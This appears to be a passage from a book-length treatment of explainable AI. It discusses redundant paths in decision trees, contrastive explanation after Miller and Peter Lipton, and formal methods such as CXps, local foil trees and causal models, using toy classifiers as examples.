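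Ignatiev and colleagues take an example from a textbook, a tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It first checks the length. If the text is long, the prediction is Skip. If it is short, the tree checks whether it starts a new thread or follows up an old one, and predicts Read for a new thread. For a short follow-up, it checks the author, and predicts Read if the user knows the author and Skip otherwise. A fourth feature, whether the user reads at home or at work, plays no part. The tree has four paths:

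| Conditions on the path | Prediction | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Skip | Long |
| Short, new thread | Read | Short, new thread |
| Short, follow-up, unknown author | Skip | Follow-up, unknown author |
| Short, follow-up, known author | Read | Short, known author |

The path for a short follow-up by a known author has three conditions, but "short" and "known author" are enough to predict Read, because the tree also predicts Read for any short text that starts a new thread, whoever wrote it. The thread condition is on the path only because the tree checks the thread before the author. On the path to Skip for a short follow-up by an unknown author, "short" is unnecessary, since the tree would predict Skip for a long text anyway.

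Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path *explanation-redundant* if at least one of its conditions can be removed without changing the prediction. Such a path is still a true feature rule, but the unnecessary condition keeps it from being a sufficient reason.

### Why better trees don't solve the problem

We might hope to avoid redundancy by building the tree more carefully. Izza and colleagues prove that this is sometimes impossible. Their example is a function of *m* features, each either 0 or 1, whose output is 1 if at least one feature is 1:

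*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ) = *x*₁ ∨ *x*₂ ∨ … ∨ *x*ₘ

Suppose an alarm goes off if any of ten sensors detects smoke. A decision tree for this alarm starts by checking one sensor. If that sensor detects smoke, the output is settled. Otherwise, the tree checks another, and so on. Whatever the order, one path goes through nine clear sensors to a tenth that detects smoke. That path has ten conditions, yet smoke at the tenth sensor is enough to set off the alarm. With *m* sensors, the path is *m* times as long as the reason needed, so the gap can grow without limit. Every tree for this function that avoids pointless checks has the same shape, so even the smallest possible tree has such a path.

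Izza and colleagues also work out which functions can be represented by a tree with no redundant paths. In such a tree, the conditions on every path form a sufficient reason, and each input follows exactly one path. It must therefore be possible to describe each class by a set of sufficient reasons, no two of which apply to the same input.

The book-reading function fails this test. It has two sufficient reasons for Read, {short, new thread} and {short, known author}. A tree without redundancy would need a path for each, because only the first covers a short text in a new thread by an unknown author, and only the second covers a short follow-up by a known one. But a short text in a new thread by a known author fits both reasons, and it can't follow two paths. Every tree for this function therefore has at least one redundant path.

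### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues argue that functions without this problem are very unlikely to arise in practice. To measure redundancy, they trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) is designed to produce understandable trees, and they limited its trees to six levels. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) had no depth limit and produced deeper trees on average.

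| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of paths that were redundant | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Average share of possible inputs that follow redundant paths | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Highest share of possible inputs for any dataset | 89% | 98% |

The paper concludes that these trees cannot give a succinct explanation for the "vast majority" of instances. That is true of the worst trees but not of the average one. The shares also count every combination of feature values equally, including combinations that may never occur, so they don't measure how many real users would see a redundant explanation. Limiting the inputs to more realistic ones still would not make any of the unnecessary conditions necessary.

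The share of redundant paths varied greatly between datasets. IAI's tree for a dataset about cars had 22 paths, 86% of them redundant. Its tree for handwritten digits was larger, with 61 paths, and none were redundant.

In IAI's shallow trees, a redundant path usually had only one or two unnecessary conditions, which most readers could probably tolerate. The problem is much worse in deep trees. One ITI tree for thyroid data had a path of length 40 that contained sufficient reasons with only five or six features. The path may be so much longer partly because it tests some features more than once. In a tree for another dataset, a path of length 10 contained 39 sufficient reasons, each with two to four features.

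Izza and colleagues also list 24 decision trees from textbooks and other publications. All of them had at least one redundant path, and the share of redundant paths ranged from 11% to 80%. The book-reading tree is on the list, at 50%. Most of these trees are small teaching examples, so they are weak evidence about trees in everyday use, but they show how easily experts overlook the problem.

A small tree can still give explanations that are longer than necessary. Trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that search for the best small tree, were no better, with unnecessary conditions in between 55% and 75% of their paths. In one of these trees, which classifies positions in noughts and crosses, a path requires X to be in the bottom-right and top-right squares and absent from the centre, top-left and bottom-left squares. The two squares containing X are enough for the prediction, so the other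 three conditions are unnecessary.

### Removing the unnecessary conditions

The deletion procedure fixes this. It works on a path just as it does on an instance, and it is fast because it only has to check that the remaining conditions still rule out every path to a different class.

Two paths in the tree lead to Skip, and a short follow-up by a known author takes neither. The first path requires a long text, and only the condition "short" rules it out. The second requires a short follow-up by an unknown author, and only "known author" rules it out. Both conditions therefore have to stay in the rule. The thread condition can go because it isn't needed to rule out either path.

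Removing the redundancy takes time at most proportional to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. On an ordinary laptop, Izza and colleagues needed 0.06 seconds on average to remove it from an IAI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one. For ITI, the average was 0.29 seconds, longer than the training, but no tree took more than 5.4 seconds. The result is a sufficient reason, though not necessarily the shortest one.

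The repaired path can also be more informative than an ordinary sufficient reason, because it keeps the ranges that the tree uses. For example, a tree that predicts reoffending might check whether a person is 25 or younger. For a 20-year-old, an ordinary sufficient reason would fix the age at 20, whereas the repaired path keeps the whole range and so covers many more people.

### What the program checked and what the prediction needed

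Someone could defend the full path as an accurate record of the program's steps, since the program checked the length, then the thread, then the author. A sufficient reason leaves out these steps and describes only the function that the program computes, meaning which inputs lead to which outputs.

We can see the difference by rearranging the book-reading tree so that it checks the author before the thread. The new tree makes the same predictions, but its path for a short follow-up by a known author is just "short, known author", because it never gets to the thread check. The path therefore depends on the order of the checks, even though the sufficient reason is the same for both trees.

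A sufficient reason can also include features that the program never checked. The original tree skips a long follow-up by an unknown author after checking only its length. Yet {follow-up, unknown author} is also a sufficient reason for Skip, because the tree would have skipped the text even if it had been short. This reason is useful to someone wondering whether a shorter version would get read, but it would mislead a programmer tracing what happened. Izza and colleagues avoid this by keeping only reasons contained in the path, so the program checked every condition they report.

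Someone who asks "Why did the program predict Read?" may therefore want the steps the program took or the facts that were enough to settle the prediction. The full path shows the steps. A developer looking for a fault needs all of it, including the checks that turned out not to matter, and so does a user who wants to know why the program asked about the thread. MYCIN's WHY command served a similar purpose by explaining what the program was doing at that moment.

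For the second question, the full path can mislead. Being a follow-up can only count against a text, since changing a follow-up to a new thread never turns Read into Skip. But a user who reads "because it was short, a follow-up and by a known author" will assume that being a follow-up counted in the text's favour. Izza and colleagues worry about the same effect in medicine, where unnecessary conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter. For most people affected by a prediction, the shortened path is the better answer, and it takes almost no computation.

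Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving succinct explanations. Zachary Lipton also denies that trees are intrinsically interpretable, but the redundancy result supports his view only under this definition. Unnecessary steps don't matter to a developer who values trees because every step can be inspected.

But shortening a rule does not address Clancey's objection. The tetracycline rule has only one condition, the child's age, so it can't be shortened, and a student who reads it still won't learn what the drug does to teeth.

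## Why this rather than that: Miller's case for contrastive explanation

MYCIN's developers learned what its rules left out only when Clancey tried to teach with them. Researchers in explainable AI risk similar surprises, according to Miller, because most of them rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't. Miller therefore looked at how people explain things to each other, surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The survey discusses only a subset of these, which Miller chose for being current and relevant, so it is one reader's synthesis and not a tally of results. It reports four main findings:

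1. Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one event happened instead of another.
2. People select explanations. They rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they pick out one or two causes under the influence of certain biases.
3. Probabilities probably don't matter. Citing a cause works better than citing a statistical relationship, and the likeliest explanation is not always the best one for a person.
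4. Explanations are social. They pass on knowledge in a conversation, and they depend on what the explainer thinks the other person believes.

The first finding directly challenges feature rules. A sufficient reason depends on the classifier, the input and the range of possible inputs, but not on what the user expected. If Miller is right, two users who expected different labels may need different answers.

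### From surprise to a foil

Miller starts from evidence that people tend to ask why an event happened when they find it abnormal or unexpected. Someone who finds an event unexpected presumably expected something else. The event is the fact, and what the person expected is the foil. So even someone who mentions only the fact is asking why it occurred instead of the foil.

The first step does not cover every case. Miller acknowledges that people also ask for explanations out of curiosity, or to test a student. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, add that some foils are ideals rather than expectations. In 2006, 61% of Belgians of working age had jobs. Someone who expected the European average of 64.4% might ask why the figure was lower, and so might someone who expected 61% but wanted it to reach the European Union's target of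 70%. Likewise, a loan applicant who was sure the bank would refuse can still ask why it didn't approve the loan.

The two motives call for different answers, even when the foil is the same. For Weber and Van Bouwel, an answer to a surprised person has to point out a causally relevant fact that the person overlooked. Their example is a wartime pamphlet that was meant to persuade Black Americans to enlist but raised readers' confidence instead, because the argument for enlisting was mainly in the text and most readers looked only at the pictures. Someone who wants to reach an ideal needs a cause that people can change, such as the missing sewage system in a city with repeated cholera outbreaks. "You are too young" might satisfy a surprised loan applicant, but it would be little use to one who wanted to know what to do next.

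Experiments can test the step from surprise to foil. In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people 15 short scenes. In one, only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning would work better than opening the window, and it is hotter outside than inside. Sally then opens the window, and somebody asks why. One group chose which contrast the questioner had in mind: Sally instead of Frank opening the window, opening it instead of leaving it shut, or opening it instead of turning on the air conditioning. The other three groups judged the alternatives without seeing the why-question. One said what could happen next before learning what did, another picked the alternative closest to what happened, and the last said what could have happened instead.

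The last group's answers matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for the advance predictions. In a second analysis, the advance predictions did worse than treating all three foils as equally likely. Apparently, listeners do more than work out what the questioner would have predicted, because learning what happened changes which alternatives seem plausible. This supports a looser version of Miller's argument, in which the foil is what now seems as if it should have happened. But asking "What could have happened instead?" is close to asking for a foil, so the close match is not very surprising. The experiment also measured what listeners inferred, not what real questioners were thinking.

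### How the foil changes the answer

Miller illustrates the importance of the foil with the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The questioner might mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than the window" or "rather than Michael opening it". "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. It is a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action equally well. If the foil is Michael opening the door, the answer works only if he was not hot too.

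The philosopher van Fraassen had made the same point with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which can mean "rather than throw it away", "rather than another fruit" or "rather than Satan eating it". He concluded that the question is incomplete until context supplies a *contrast class*, the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam didn't throw the apple away, but not why he ate it rather than another fruit.

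*Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells Alan Garfinkel's example of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. Sutton's answer may have been true, and he understood every word of the priest's question.

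A classifier's explanation can fail to answer the user's question in the same way. Suppose a user expected Bee and asks why the arthropod program labelled a picture Fly. "Because it has five eyes" may be true and relevant to the label, but bees in Miller's table also have five eyes, so it doesn't explain why the label is Fly rather than Bee.

### Peter Lipton's Difference Condition

These examples show that the foil matters, but they don't provide a test for whether an answer fits it. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton looked for such a test by asking why the same cause explains an event to one person and not to another. During a famine in India, a farmer may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Both causes are real. Lipton suggests the farmer is comparing this year with other years, and the official India with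 other countries.

His test is known as the *Difference Condition*. To explain why P rather than Q, an answer must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q, made up of

(a) a cause of P, and

(b) the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q.

In the famine example, P is this year's famine in India. If Q is a famine in India last year, the drought meets both parts of the condition, as long as there was no drought that year. If Q is a famine in another country that also had a drought, the drought fails part (b), but the lack of stored food may meet it.

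Peter Lipton defends the condition against two rival accounts. In the first, we explain the fact and then show that it ruled out the foil. This can't be right when Smith developed paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not, because Smith's paresis didn't prevent Jones from developing it too. Yet if only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis.

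The other account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that we should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lewis once went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. His wish to see good friends doesn't explain the choice, because he had friends at both places and the wish would also have been a cause of going to Oxford. The invitation from Monash does explain it. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's requirement, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. The Difference Condition correctly rules out the Monash invitation in that case, because it requires that there be no corresponding invitation from Oxford.

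Peter Lipton's account depends heavily on the word "corresponding", which he admits he cannot fully define. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that is irrelevant to why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* discusses a related puzzle about milk that went off because Clover failed to put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have kept if the Queen had put it back, but nobody would accept her failure to do so as the explanation.

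Peter Lipton also concedes that the condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. When a user asks why the program labelled image J Spider instead of Beetle, there is only one picture and one label. ExplAgent, the explanation function in Miller's dialogue, therefore compares the animal with a typical beetle. In Miller's table, however, spiders and beetles differ in legs, eyes, compound eyes and wings. The classifier described earlier, which checks legs, then the stinger, then eyes, would label an eight-legged animal Spider however many eyes it had. For that program, "it has eight eyes, while beetles have two" would cite a real difference between the animals, but one that did not affect the label.

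Peter Lipton holds that we often compare two cases because we can't compare one case with itself as it would have been if the event had not occurred. We can't observe Smith without paresis, for example. With a classifier, we can come much closer by changing the input and running the program again. If we change only a typical spider's legs, from eight to six, the three-step program outputs Beetle. If we change only its eyes, from eight to two, the output is still Spider, so the legs made the difference.

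### Foils and counterfactual causes

Researchers use "counterfactual" both for an outcome that did not occur and for a condition that did not hold. Miller calls the alternative outcome the foil and reserves "counterfactual" for the case in which the cause was absent. If Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot, the foil is her leaving it closed, and the counterfactual cause is her not being hot.

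In Besch and Gerstenberg's notation, a full contrastive explanation has the form "*E* rather than *E*′ because *C* rather than *C*′", where *E*′ is the foil and *C*′ is the alternative condition. The program labeled image J Spider (*E*) rather than Beetle (*E*′) because the animal had eight legs (*C*) rather than six (*C*′). People often leave out *E*′ and *C*′ and rely on the listener to fill them in, and Sutton and the priest filled in *E*′ differently.

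The distinction matters because it is usually easier to reason from a condition to an outcome than the other way round. If we give the three-step program a fly with two eyes instead of five, it answers Beetle. But if we ask how the fly would have differed had the answer been Beetle, there are several possibilities, because the program would also have given that label to a fly with eight eyes. The problem is far worse outside computing. Peter Lipton points out that if a runner had not won a race, almost anything might have been different beforehand, including many things about the other runners.

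A specific foil reduces this vagueness in two ways. It narrows how the event might have failed to happen, since "if Johnson had lost to Christie" is more definite than "if Johnson had lost". A foil that actually occurred elsewhere also holds fixed whatever the two cases share. When we compare India with other drought-stricken countries, we take the drought for granted and look for another cause. We can do this without knowing in advance everything the cases have in common.

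### Why a contrast can be easier to explain

A contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone, because it takes so much for granted. Gijsbers quotes an example from Peter Lipton, who went to see the play *Jumpers* on an evening when *Candide* was also on. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all.

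Miller applies this to the arthropods. "It has six legs" is enough to explain why the program labelled an animal Beetle instead of Spider, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers, whereas a plain explanation of the label would have to cite all the causes. But the beetle is not the best example, because it is the only animal in Miller's table with two eyes. If those four animals are the only possible inputs, "it has two eyes" guarantees the label and is as short as the contrastive explanation.

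The advantage is clearer with a fly. If all 72 combinations of feature values are possible, the three-step program's only sufficient reason for labelling a typical fly Fly is {six legs, five eyes, no stinger}. A contrastive answer needs only one of these three features. If the user expected Spider, the six legs are enough, because a fly with eight legs would have got that label. The missing stinger is enough if the user expected Bee, and the five eyes are enough if the user expected Beetle.

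"Why Fly rather than not Fly?" rules out none of these alternatives, so the answer needs all three conditions. Gijsbers argues that, in general, the answer to such a question must cover every way the fact could have failed to occur. For a famine, that would mean an endless list of causes. For a classifier, the answer is much more manageable, at least if the user is asking only about the inputs, because a sufficient reason excludes every other class and may still be short. However, the full rule doesn't always divide into separate conditions. The program mentioned earlier labels anything with a stinger or four wings Bee, so a typical bee, which has both, loses its label only if both features change.

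Peter Lipton says contrastive explanation provides "sufficiency on the cheap". Hempel's model requires premises that guarantee the event, which are very hard to find outside simple systems. A contrastive answer only has to supply what was missing from the background that fact and foil share. Even when a full deduction is available, it may not answer the question. A typical deduction of why the mercury rose in a thermometer assumes that the glass did not break, so it can't explain why the mercury rose rather than broke the glass. A complete list of the causes of a car's black smoke would also be a poor guide to repairing the car, because many of those causes keep the engine running too. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

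### Four types of question

Contrasts need not be between two outcomes for the same object. Miller reports a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber with four types of question, which apply readily to a classifier:

| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does object *a* have property P? | Why did the program label image J Spider? |
| P-contrast | Why does *a* have P rather than Q? | Why did it label image J Spider rather than Beetle? |
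| O-contrast | Why does *a* have P, while object *b* has Q? | Why did it label image J Spider but image K Beetle? |
| T-contrast | Why does *a* have P at one time but Q at another? | Why did it label image J Spider today but Beetle last week? |

In the P-contrast, fact and foil exclude each other, since the program gives each picture only one label. In the O-contrast, both labels occurred, so the user can look for differences between two actual pictures, as a doctor can with Smith and Jones. In the T-contrast, if the picture and its recorded features are the same as last week, no feature of the animal can explain the change, and the likely cause is that somebody retrained or altered the program. A feature rule for today's label would be true but would leave out that cause. Miller's later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), formally defines two forms, "Why P rather than Q?" and "Why P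 but Q?"

### Are all why-questions contrastive?

Miller says most authors in this area hold the strong thesis that every why-question has a foil, and lists Peter Lipton among them. But according to Gijsbers, Lipton was agnostic about whether there are non-contrastive questions, and *Making a Difference* claims only that many why-questions are contrastive. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) similarly says only that people typically understand "Why?" relative to alternatives that depend on the context and their interests.

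Van Bouwel and Weber reject the strong thesis, so their classification includes plain-fact questions. They argue that people ask these mainly out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that a good answer traces an unbroken chain of causes over time. A defender of the thesis could reply that the curious person has a vague foil, or many at once. That may be true, but a foil too vague to state would not help anyone choose an answer.

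Weber and Van Bouwel's later paper has a stronger counterexample. A historian may ask why there were revolutions in France, Russia and China, wanting to know what the three had in common. One answer is that all three states were under military or economic pressure from abroad. The historian could also ask why some other country had no revolution, but that is a further question. An entomologist could similarly ask why the program had labelled 50 different pictures Spider. The feature rule "All of them show eight-legged animals" would be a good answer.

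The philosophers Humphreys and Markwick object that people can simply want to know why a sample of copper burned green, without wondering why it was not red. Gijsbers thinks this version is easy to answer, because the question still contrasts green with other colours. He therefore imagines someone who asks why there is a green flame here and rejects every foil offered, whether another colour, another object or no flame. The only contrast left is between there being a green flame here and there not being one. David-Hillel Ruben, another critic, calls this wording a "tedious pleonasm" for the plain question. If the thesis holds only because "rather than not" counts as a contrast, it is true but trivial.

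Other critics accept that people ask contrastive questions but try to reduce them to plain ones. Dennis Temple and John Carroll hold that explaining why P rather than Q is just explaining P and explaining not-Q. This conflicts with Peter Lipton's theatre example, in which he could explain the contrast without explaining P. Carroll replies that a preference for contemporary plays does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with the example of someone who keeps sticking a knife into their own hand and says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. This explains why they chose the knife over the fire, but hardly explains why they are stabbing themselves.

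Gijsbers thinks the reduction can still work in a form suggested by Christopher Hitchcock. Explaining why P rather than Q then means explaining P on the assumption that one of the two was going to happen. If Peter Lipton was going to see one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain why he saw the one he did. A contrastive explanation is therefore part of a full explanation, which combines the answers to every possible contrast. Gijsbers concludes that the two sides disagree only about which of these should be called an "explanation".

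He adds that nobody ever gives a full explanation of an everyday event. Suppose a man sees a colleague fall past his third-floor window and asks why. Someone could answer that the colleague was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier and that nothing was in the way. That answer is true and enough to predict the event, but it leaves the man puzzled, because he wanted to know why his colleague was falling at all instead of being safely inside. A feature rule can likewise be sufficient and still leave the person who asked puzzled.

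Gijsbers's account fits classifiers well, except that a user can sometimes have the complete answer about the inputs, because the program's classes and possible inputs are limited. This makes the plain question more reasonable for a classifier than for a famine, and it weakens Miller's case for treating every question about a prediction as contrastive. None of these objections refutes the weaker claim that many users have a foil in mind and that a good answer depends on it.

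### Describing people or designing systems

Miller's first finding describes how people explain things to each other, but he draws conclusions from it about how AI systems should explain themselves. He supports this step partly by citing Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle's argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect the kinds of explanation they expect from humans. That is a reason to support contrastive questions, but only experiments with users can show whether contrastive answers help people understand a model better.

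The recommendation also doesn't depend on the strong thesis. A system that ignores foils will often tell users things that don't bear on their questions, even if some why-questions have no foil. If every question had one, the system would still have to work out what it was. Miller says people are good at inferring foils, for example from language and tone, but a program may have only a typed question to go on. Besch and Gerstenberg also gave their scenes to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B picked the foil most popular with people in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two smaller models managed 6 and 5. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that users may need to state the foil explicitly. Newer models may do better, but asking users to do so is a sensible precaution when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

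If a classifier has four classes, the program could easily let the user pick the label they expected, or show one short answer for each of the other three. With thousands of classes, it would have to ask or guess which label the user expected. It should also offer the full feature rule to anyone who has no foil in mind, or who needs a guarantee rather than a comparison.

Letting users choose the foil has another advantage, because the foil determines which causes appear in the explanation. If a bank compares a rejected applicant with someone who earns three times as much, the explanation will probably be about income. If the applicant asks about a neighbour with the same income who got the loan, the bank will have to name a different cause.

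## Computing a contrastive answer from a model

Once an applicant has named a foil, the bank must still determine what separates that foil from the decision. The simplest formal method looks for the smallest changes to the input that would have led the model to predict anything else, so it doesn't use a specific foil. Its answers are closely related to feature rules.

### CXps

Ignatiev and colleagues define a *CXp* by two conditions that mirror those for a sufficient reason. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* the instance and *C* a set of its features. *C* is a CXp for the prediction *f*(*x*) if

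(a) some possible input *x*′ has the same values as *x* on all the features outside *C*, but *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), and

(b) no smaller set contained in *C* meets condition (a).

Suppose again that the four rows of Miller's table are the only possible inputs. The fly differs from the other three animals as follows:

| Animal | Features on which it differs from the fly |
|---|---|
| Beetle | Eyes |
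| Bee | Stinger, wings |
| Spider | Legs, eyes, compound eyes, wings |

The fly therefore has two CXps, {eyes} and {stinger, wings}. Changing the eyes from five to two gives a beetle. Changing only the stinger gives an animal that isn't in the table, so the wings have to change too, which gives a bee. The spider's four features meet condition (a) but not (b), because they include the eyes.

CXps can reveal that a classifier relies on unexpected features. Ignatiev and colleagues trained one to tell genuine handwritten digits from imitations generated by a neural network. For a genuine 6, changing a single pixel was often enough to reverse the classification, and many of these pixels were at the edge of the image, far from the digit. The imitations sometimes had stray grey pixels there, which genuine images rarely did, and the classifier had learned to rely on this difference.

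### Why CXps and sufficient reasons fit together

A set *hits* a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them. It is a *minimal hitting set* if removing any member would stop it from hitting the collection. To hit both of the fly's CXps, a set needs the eyes and either the stinger or the wings. The minimal hitting sets are {eyes, stinger} and {eyes, wings}, which are exactly the sets of features in the fly's two sufficient reasons.

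Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons are the two CXps, {eyes} and {stinger, wings}. The eyes are in both sufficient reasons, so {eyes} hits both. A set without the eyes must contain the stinger to hit one and the wings to hit the other.

We can prove this from the table of differences. Fixing some of the fly's features guarantees the label Fly only if every other animal differs from the fly on at least one of them. Otherwise, an animal with another label would match all the fixed values. So the fixed features must hit every row of the table. Hitting both CXps is enough, because the only other row, the spider's, contains one of the CXps. The sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the CXps.

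For the other direction, letting some features vary can change the label only if the fixed features don't guarantee it. They don't guarantee it when they contain no complete sufficient reason, which means that the varying features include at least one feature from each sufficient reason. So the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. Neither argument depends on anything specific to flies, so the result holds for any classifier with a finite number of features.

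Ignatiev and colleagues derived the result from work on diagnosis that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s. The result lets a solver use each kind of explanation to find more of the other until it has listed them all. On six datasets, with models made of many small trees, their program averaged between 0.1 and 17 seconds per instance. CXps averaged between 1.4 and 3.6 features, depending on the dataset, and tended to be smaller than sufficient reasons. Many had only one feature, which therefore belongs to every sufficient reason, as the fly's eyes do.

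Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer contrastive explanations (CXps) to sufficient reasons because CXps are shorter. But there are usually more of them. In a German credit dataset, each applicant had an average of 67 CXps and 59 sufficient reasons, so someone still has to decide which ones to show.

### Ruling out a foil and reaching it

A CXp answers the question "Why Fly rather than anything else?" If the user expected Spider, neither of the fly's CXps is much use, because one leads to a beetle and the other to a bee. Ignatiev and colleagues call the answer for a named foil a *targeted* CXp. To find one, they reverse the deletion procedure, starting with every feature free and fixing each in turn to the instance's value whenever the foil would remain possible.

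For the fly and the foil Bee, the procedure can fix the legs, the eyes and the compound eyes, since bees share all three values. It can't fix the stinger or the wings, so the answer is {stinger, wings}. For the foil Spider, it can fix only the missing stinger, so the answer is the other four features. This four-feature set isn't among the ordinary CXps. The hitting-set result for sufficient reasons doesn't apply to targeted CXps.

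The foil Bee also shows that "the difference" between fact and foil can mean either a feature that rules out the foil or all the changes needed to reach it. Every bee in the table has a stinger and four wings, so the missing stinger alone is enough to rule out a bee, as are the two wings. Reaching the foil requires changing both features, so "It has no stinger" is a complete answer in the first sense but only half of one in the second.

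The gap depends on which inputs are possible. If all 72 combinations are possible, and the program is the classifier that checks legs, then the stinger, then eyes, adding a stinger to the fly is enough to change its label to Bee. The feature that rules out the foil, Bee, is then also the only one that has to change to get that label.

An entomologist checking a label needs only one feature that rules out the alternative, but someone who wants to know how close the program came to answering Bee needs the whole change to the input that would have produced that answer. Researchers rarely say which they mean by a contrastive explanation, and some methods mix the two.

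### Local foil trees

Solvers need a logical description of the model. An early method for named foils needed only the model's outputs. van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, approximated the model around one instance with a decision tree. The method works as follows:

1. Take the model's prediction as the fact, and get the foil from the user or use the second most likely class.
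2. Collect or generate other inputs and record the model's prediction for each.
3. Train a decision tree to separate the foil from all other classes, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the instance.
4. Find the leaf that the instance reaches, called the *fact-leaf*, and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil, called the *foil-leaf*.
5. Remove the conditions that the two paths share, merge any remaining conditions on the same feature, and report what the foil's path requires.

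They tested the method on three small datasets, with four kinds of model for each. The explanations had 1.33 conditions on average, although the datasets had between 4 and 13 features. The trees matched the models' predictions well, with an average score of 0.93 out of 1. For three of the models that predicted diabetes, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil and returned an empty explanation.

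Short answers like these can still be wrong. In the paper's sample dialogue, which uses a well-known collection of iris measurements, a user asks why a flower is a setosa and not a versicolor. The system replies that a versicolor would have a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width above 3.3 cm. This seems backwards, because in that collection the setosas have the narrow petals and every versicolor has petals at least 1 cm wide. A user who didn't know irises couldn't notice this.

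The method can also list more changes than are needed, because it compares two paths without checking the instance's other features. Suppose a user of the three-step arthropod classifier asks why a typical spider isn't a beetle. The spider's path is "eight legs", and the beetle's is "six legs, no stinger, not five eyes". The paths share no conditions, so the answer would list all three of the beetle's. But a typical spider has no stinger and eight eyes, so it already meets two of them, and only its number of legs needs to change.

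The nearest foil-leaf may also cover very few inputs or classify them badly, so van der Waa and colleagues suggest favouring more accurate leaves even if they give longer answers. The answers to "Why A and not B?" and "Why B and not A?" are not symmetrical, because each question needs a tree that recognises its foil, which is B in the first and A in the second.

### Miller's causal model

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* starts from causes instead of rules. It describes the arthropod program as a *structural causal model*, with a variable for each feature and an equation that computes the output from those variables. If an animal's features match a row of the table, the output is that row's label, and otherwise it is Unknown.

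Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already defined an *actual cause* in such a model. Roughly, a set of values is an actual cause of an outcome if changing them, while holding certain other variables fixed, would change the outcome, and if every value in the set is needed. Each of a bee's five features is therefore a cause of the label Bee, because changing any one of them gives Unknown. Each is also a CXp by itself, and the only sufficient reason contains all five. So in this model, the answer to "Why not anything else?" lists all five features.

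Naming a foil shortens the list of causes. To answer "Why Bee rather than Fly?", Miller follows Peter Lipton's Difference Condition. He pairs each cause of the fact with the value that would have helped to cause the foil, and keeps only the pairs that differ. This removes the legs, eyes and compound eyes, which are the same for both, and leaves a stinger rather than none and four wings rather than two.

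Miller says the wings alone would be a perfectly satisfactory answer, even from someone who knew nothing else about the animal. This is true if the answer only has to rule out the foil, the fly. But in Miller's model, giving the bee two wings would not make it a fly, because it would still have a stinger, and the program would answer Unknown. Miller also proves that changing the complete set of differences does produce the foil, which is the other sense of "the difference".

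Three more details make the model more useful to the person asking. An explanation leaves out what the user already knows, so someone who has seen the stinger is told only about the wings. It also gives the foil's value alongside the actual one. If a spider has lost a leg and the program answers Unknown, the explanation for "Why not Spider?" is that the animal has seven legs rather than eight. If no input could have produced the foil, as with Octopus, there is no difference to cite, and Miller thinks the system should report that the foil was impossible.

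The question "Why P here but Q there?" compares two actual situations, so the method doesn't need to construct a hypothetical one. If the program labelled one picture Bee and another Fly, the foil's values come from the second picture. For typical animals, the answer is the same two pairs.

The two situations may also involve different versions of the program. In one of Miller's examples, a program classifies a bee with five legs as Unknown, while an extended version that can read labels people have attached to the images classifies it as Bee. The explanation includes both the changed equation and the attached label.

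Miller assumes that whoever gives the explanation knows the causal model. That is easy for a table of four animals. A large neural network also has equations, but far too many for anyone to cite. An explanation would therefore need coarser variables, and someone would have to show that those variables describe the network correctly.

### Keeping what fact and foil share

Leaving out shared features shortens an answer, but it can remove something the user needs. Suppose the user asks why an insect was labelled Fly rather than Bee. Flies and bees both have five eyes, so the answer "it has no stinger" omits the eyes. But a beetle also has no stinger, so the missing stinger explains the label Fly only if we assume the insect has five eyes.

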